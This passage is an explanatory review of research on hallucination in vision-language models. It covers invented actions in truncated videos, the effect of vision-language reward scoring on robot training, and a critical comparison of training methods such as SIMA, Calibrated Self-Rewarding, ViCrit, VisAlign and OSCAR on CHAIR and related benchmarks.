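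### What has changed in newer models?

In newer tests, models also report the end of an action that the video cuts off. Chen and colleagues removed the ending from clips of dives, jumps and throws. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.4% on whether the diver enters the water when diving clips stopped 10% of the way through, 27.6% when they stopped at 30%, and 0.5% when they stopped at 70%, with the diver still in the air. GPT-4V had similar trouble with reversed sequences in HallusionBench, where it also reported the usual course of events.

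This also happens without a leading question. When asked only to describe the shortened clips, nine of the ten models included the missing ending in 36% to 67% of their descriptions. The exception was Tarsier2-7B, at 5.7%, so even a small model can mostly avoid the error. All ten were open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

In NOAH, the open models invented 22% to 52% of the events they described. Larger closed models did better, but 44.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions still contained at least one invented event. Gemini may have had some advantage because an earlier Gemini model had refined the reference descriptions. Lee and colleagues blame a "narrative prior", a preference for a coherent story over what the video shows, but their controlled test supports only a small effect. Adding one frame from another video to eight original frames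 raised the share of invented events in three open models by 1.6 to 4 percentage points, from baselines of 25% to 48%.

In the same study, the share of invented events for mPLUG-Owl3 fell from 36.7% with 8 frames to 21.5% with 64. Some of the errors in Mementos may therefore come from showing models so few frames.

*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on pairs of generated videos that share a background but differ in what happens. (The first author is Haojian Huang, not Furong Huang.) Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.15% on the yes-or-no questions, and people scored 74.32%. The human score suggests that some of the videos or questions are difficult or unclear, but the model still scored about 25 points lower.

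The search for failures now includes newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

All of these tests are designed to find errors. For *NextMe-800* (2026), a project on predicting people's behavior from months of first-person video, annotators checked 613 caption segments from randomly chosen clips of ordinary life. They flagged no error in 88.25% of the segments, and more than one annotator flagged an error in only 3.36%. The typical mistakes were small, such as confusing the left and right hands. Annotators can miss errors, and the researchers excluded one who had missed too many planted ones. Even so, the contrast with AutoHallusion's 97.7% shows how much the choice of test affects how common errors appear to be.

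### Why invented actions matter for robots

Wang and colleagues were particularly concerned about robot training. Some researchers train robots by using a vision-language model to score each attempt, and the robot learns to do whatever scores well. If the model describes the arm as using the handle when it actually gripped the drawer's side, the robot could get credit for something it didn't do.

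If the score only measures whether the drawer ends up open, the mistake about the handle is harmless. It becomes a problem when the method matters, perhaps because gripping the side would damage the drawer. Inventing the outcome is worse, since the robot then gets credit for a task it failed.

Later work found that scoring errors matter for robot training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with scoring models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and how well the robot learned. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, with progress scored from 1 to 5, and no model did well across all tasks. The test measured errors in the final score, whatever their cause, so it doesn't show how many came from invented actions.

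*VLAW* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-4B to judge whether a robot had succeeded. When asked for a plain "yes" or "no", the model too often judged failed attempts successful. Accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8 reduced these errors.

Lee and colleagues changed the training data instead. Most robot recordings show successes, so they made examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions and by cutting videos off before the task was finished. The cut-off videos closely resemble the shortened diving clips. The two models they trained ranked first and fourth of the 22. Real robots learned better with scores from the larger model than with scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with scores from people.

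## Can training make a model rely more on the image?

Huang and her collaborators have proposed several training methods to reduce hallucination, and each lowered the error rate on at least some tests. It is harder to show that the models now rely more on the image, because a model can also avoid false statements by saying less.

### Preference tuning and the CHAIR measures

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, so that it becomes likelier to give the better one. SIMA, the first of these methods, uses a common version called direct preference optimization. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training minimizes

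$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability from a frozen copy made before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. The loss does not measure whether either answer matches the image, so the result depends on how the pairs are chosen.

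Most of these papers measure success with CHAIR, which checks captions for invented objects and has two versions. Suppose a model writes four captions that mention five objects each. It invents a bowl of fruit in one caption, and a cup and a chair in another.

- CHAIR_S is the share of captions with at least one invented object: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented: 3 of 20, or 15%.

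These are close to the real scores of LLaVA-1.5, the open model in several of the experiments. Both scores would improve if the model stopped earlier, since invented objects tend to come late in a description. CHAIR scores are therefore more informative alongside caption length or the number of real objects the captions mention.

### SIMA

In SIMA, a model produces and judges its own preference pairs. Wang and colleagues took 17,000 prompts from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset already used to train LLaVA-1.5. The model answers each prompt twice, once by always choosing the most likely next token and once with some randomness. It then picks the better answer using a "critic prompt" with three criteria: how accurately each answer describes the objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. The chosen and rejected answers form the pairs for preference tuning.

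The results for the 7-billion-parameter model (7B) include comparisons with two variants of the method. One removes the three criteria from the critic prompt. The other skips the critic and always treats the dataset's reference answer as better than the model's own.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Mementos objects (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 50.8% | 11.7% | 39.29% |
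| Reference answer preferred | 47.3% | 11.2% | 43.67% |
| SIMA without the criteria | 41.5% | 10.8% | 41.55% |
| SIMA | 40.9% | 10.4% | 46.08% |

SIMA lowered CHAIR_S by 9.9 percentage points, but the criteria account for only 0.6 points. They improved the Mementos score more. They also raised the critic's agreement with human judges from 78.2% to 89.8% on 500 pairs, though the judges were the paper's authors. GPT-4V agreed with the judges 95.6% of the time.

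On the 13B model, CHAIR_S fell only from 48.6% to 45.8%, and CHAIR_I barely changed. Wang and colleagues trained this model for one pass through the data instead of three because it tended to overfit.

Some of the 7B model's improvement may come from writing shorter descriptions. In one of the paper's examples, a description of a cat on a bench shrinks from about 80 words to 55, and the tuned model still mentions the chairs around a table. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report SIMA's results on AMBER, a test that measures both hallucination and how many of the objects in an image a description covers, in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Coverage fell from 49.6% to 47.4%, while the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 26.1%. The loss of coverage is probably too small to explain the whole improvement.

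#### Does SIMA really need no outside model?

Wang and colleagues write that SIMA eliminates the need for external models or data, but the critic prompt includes a reference answer from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset made with GPT-4. All three criteria concern accuracy relative to this reference. The model also gets the image, but it could judge mostly by comparing texts.

Wang and colleagues defend using the reference by arguing that the model had already trained on it. That is a fair reason to say that SIMA adds no new data, but the judgments still depend on GPT-4. If GPT-4 wrongly included an object in a reference, the worse answer could win. The paper has no experiment that runs the critic without the reference, which would test the claim directly.

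The critic also makes mistakes when it has the reference description. In an example meant to show the benefit of the criteria, it picks the second of two descriptions of a market, partly because the first mentions a backpack supposedly "not present in the ground truth". But the reference mentions a man wearing a backpack, and the second description mentions a backpack too. The choice was still reasonable, since the first description also added a cell phone.

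The evidence is stronger for having the model write its own answers. Always preferring the reference lowered CHAIR_S by 3.5 points, while SIMA lowered it by 9.9. Wang and colleagues argue that pairs from another source may not contain the mistakes made by the model being trained.

### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

Calibrated Self-Rewarding, which Huang did not co-write, replaces the critic prompt with a numerical reward. The model builds answers one sentence at a time, and each candidate sentence $s$ gets a score:

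$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability that the model itself assigns to the sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image. It is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, with negative values set to zero. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a pair for preference tuning, and the whole process runs three times.

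| CHAIR_S | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| Self-rewarding | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Calibrated Self-Rewarding | 21.0% | 28.0% |

The middle row shows a method without the CLIP term, which achieved most of the reduction on the 7B model. The 3-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues used only 500 images. The 9-point difference on the 13B model is more convincing. That model's captions also grew longer, from an average of 89.7 to 107.8, so shorter captions don't explain its improvement.

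Even so, these differences don't isolate the effect of the CLIP term, because the two methods also differ in how the model judges its output. In the self-rewarding baseline, the model chooses the better of two complete answers instead of scoring sentences by probability.

#### How much does the image term count?

Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives the image term 90% of the weight, but the two terms have very different scales. If a sentence has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, $R_T$ is about 0.01. A cosine similarity of 0.25 makes $R_I$ equal to 25. After weighting, the image term contributes 22.5 and the language term 0.001. By the printed formula, the language term would almost never affect the choice, and changing $\lambda$ would make little difference.

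The results don't fit this. CHAIR_S was 40.8% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9. The combined reward also did better than the image term alone, averaging 72.39 against 67.49 across all the benchmarks. The paper's average rewards are around 0.5, which is far too low for a term that runs up to 100. Presumably the code rescales one or both terms, but the paper doesn't explain how. The experiments suggest that more weight on the image helps, but the actual balance is unclear.

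### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

Calibrated Self-Rewarding scores 21.0% and SIMA scores 40.9% (lower is better), but these results aren't directly comparable because something in the two papers' testing or training differs. Both papers also test an earlier method, POVID, which scores 48.4% in the SIMA paper and 35.2% in the Calibrated Self-Rewarding paper. That 13-point gap appears even though both papers start from LLaVA-1.5-7B and their baselines are only 2 points apart.

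The SIMA paper uses 5,000 images paired with five questions, and the other paper uses 500 images. Differences in question wording or permitted caption length could also affect the results. A fair comparison would require running both tuned models on the same images with the same instructions and settings.

Chen and colleagues' results table doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the same CHAIR scores for SIMA as the original paper but different scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B before SIMA training. In their table, SIMA appears to lower CHAIR_I from 14.3% to 10.4%, while the original paper reports a drop from 11.7% to 10.4%.

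### ViCrit

ViCrit trains a model to find a mistake in an image caption. Wang and colleagues started with detailed captions written by people, averaging 196 words. GPT-4 changed one detail in each, such as an object, a color or a number, to something plausible but wrong. The model sees the image and the altered caption and has to quote the wrong words. A program checks the answer by matching text, so ViCrit doesn't need a judge like SIMA's critic.

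Training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each caption, and attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. Finding the error counts for 90% of the reward, and using the required format counts for 10%. The dataset has 875,000 altered captions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After ViCrit | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | After ViCrit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 28.0% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 21.0% |
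| Average of eight general benchmarks | 50.61 | 53.01 | 59.78 | 63.16 |
| Planted errors found | 21.9% | 35.6% | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The general benchmarks include mathematics and charts, which are rare in the training images. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general strategy for looking at images. The 72B model complicates this explanation because it hardly improved at finding planted errors but gained more than the 7B model on the general benchmarks. Perhaps reinforcement learning improved its reasoning in some other way. The paper mainly compares the trained models with the original ones. Training the same models by reinforcement learning on a task without images would help separate the two explanations.

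The training also made the 72B model worse at finding some kinds of error. Its accuracy fell from 54.43% to 25.32% on errors in text within the image, and from 28.40% to 17.28% on spatial errors. Wang and colleagues attribute these drops to an imbalance in the training data.

A model might also find some planted errors without looking at the image. If a long caption mentions a dog twice and GPT-4 changes only one mention to a cat, the text contradicts itself. Testing the model on the captions alone would show how often it can find errors this way. Some of the human captions also contain real mistakes. Wang and colleagues corrected these for the 607-item test but don't describe doing so for the training set. During training, a model that found a real mistake instead of the planted one would get no credit.

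### Mixing the image into the text vectors

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VisAlign, changes the model's input to counter the tendency of attention to favor text. It averages all the image vectors into one vector, $\hat V$, attaches it to the vector $T_i$ for each text token, and uses a matrix $W_d$ to bring the result back to its original length:

$$\hat T_i = [T_i \,\Vert\, \hat V]\,W_d$$

The separate image vectors stay in the sequence. Every text token also carries a summary of the image, and the language model has to adapt to these altered vectors during training. The training data are the same as for the original Video-LLaVA.

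| Test | Video-LLaVA | With VisAlign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMVP (pairs of similar images) | 14.00% | 23.33% |
| POPE, accuracy | 54.10% | 57.09% |
| HallusionBench, edited images | 32.72% | 35.61% |
| HallusionBench, easy questions | 43.97% | 41.10% |
| Mementos actions, robots (F1) | 8.40% | 9.45% |
| Mementos actions, daily life (F1) | 22.40% | 20.70% |

The abstract's "+3%" on HallusionBench is a gain of 2.89 percentage points, or about 9% relative to the baseline. More than half of the gain comes from questions about text in images that the model could also answer from memory, which are one of the nine categories in the average. The abstract leaves out a loss of 2.87 points on the easy questions, which almost exactly offsets the gain.

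VisAlign's largest gain was on MMVP, where a model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. Each question has two choices, so guessing would score 25%. VisAlign raised Video-LLaVA's score from well below 25% to slightly below it.

The published POPE scores are consistent with a test in which the correct answer was "yes" for half the questions about objects and "no" for the other half. If so, the scores imply how often each model said that an absent object was present. This rate fell from about 91% to 84% for Video-LLaVA, but rose from about 2% to 36% for Open-Qwen2VL, another model Agrawal and colleagues tested. Open-Qwen2VL had been answering "no" to almost everything, and its accuracy improved because it also recognized many more of the objects that were present. The paper presents this result as a reduction in hallucination, although the rate of reporting absent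 objects, which is the most direct measure of hallucination, increased greatly.

On MME, a general test, VisAlign improved scores for the existence, number and color of objects, while scores for celebrities and landmarks fell. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the model now relies less on memorized knowledge. That would fit these changes but not the drop in the position score from 88.33 to 53.33, because the model has to use the image to judge position. One possible reason for the drop is that averaging the image vectors discards information about where things are.

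They also measured the share of attention going to the image, which rose from 63.87% to 72.26% on POPE questions, with similar increases on four other datasets. This is evidence that the method changes attention as intended, but only in the model's first layer, and more attention to the image doesn't guarantee better use of it.

### Choosing better sentences without retraining

*Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Huang jointly advised, introduces VisVM. In this method, a model proposes several versions of each sentence, and a second model picks the one likely to lead to the best overall description. On LLaVA-Next-7B, VisVM lowered CHAIR_S, the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image, from 32.4% to 26.2%. Coverage of the objects in the image rose from 63.9% to 66.8%, but each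 answer took more computation.

### Can training teach a model to guess?

Chen and colleagues raise a more general objection to learning from a stronger model. The stronger model may, for example, describe a small lamp in the background that the weaker one can't detect. Training the weaker model to produce such descriptions rewards it for mentioning things it can't see, so it learns "to guess rather than to see".

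To test this, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 10,000 image descriptions written by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained a hallucination doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training LLaVA on its own descriptions left the share about the same, at 30.6%.

The doubling probably overstates the effect. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose much less, from 7.6% to 9.2%. If the model learned to write longer descriptions, more of them would contain at least one invented object even if that share stayed the same. But the model also did worse on POPE, where description length doesn't matter, and got worse still with more training data. A stronger test would remove from the descriptions only the details that the weaker model can't see.

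The objection affects the methods to different degrees:

- **SIMA** is partly exposed. The model learns only from its own answers, but the critic favors those closest to a reference that may include details the model can't see. A lucky guess could win.
- **Calibrated Self-Rewarding** is less exposed, because it uses no reference answers. CLIP could still reward a correct guess.
- **ViCrit** doesn't train the model to reproduce the detailed captions. If the model can't see a detail and every attempt fails, the attempts teach it nothing about finding the error. If one attempt succeeds by luck or from clues in the text, training reinforces it.
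- **VisAlign** keeps Video-LLaVA's original training answers, so it neither adds to this problem nor removes it.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, OSCAR, has the model check its sentences as it writes. They found that LLaVA-1.5 often invents an object in a description but correctly answers "no" when asked whether that object is there. Removing the objects it denied lowered CHAIR_S from 49.0% to 36.0%. This suggests that the model had some visual information it failed to use while writing, a problem training might fix. However, they asked only about invented objects, so the result doesn't show how many real objects the model would also have denied.

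OSCAR then uses these checks to choose pairs for preference tuning. After three rounds of training, CHAIR_S was 27.6%. Like SIMA, OSCAR depends on more outside help than its name suggests, because part of its reward compares the objects in each description with human labels from COCO. Without that part, one round of training lowered CHAIR_S only to 45.6%, instead of 32.0%. CHAIR measures much the same thing, so OSCAR is trained on something unusually close to the metric used to test it.
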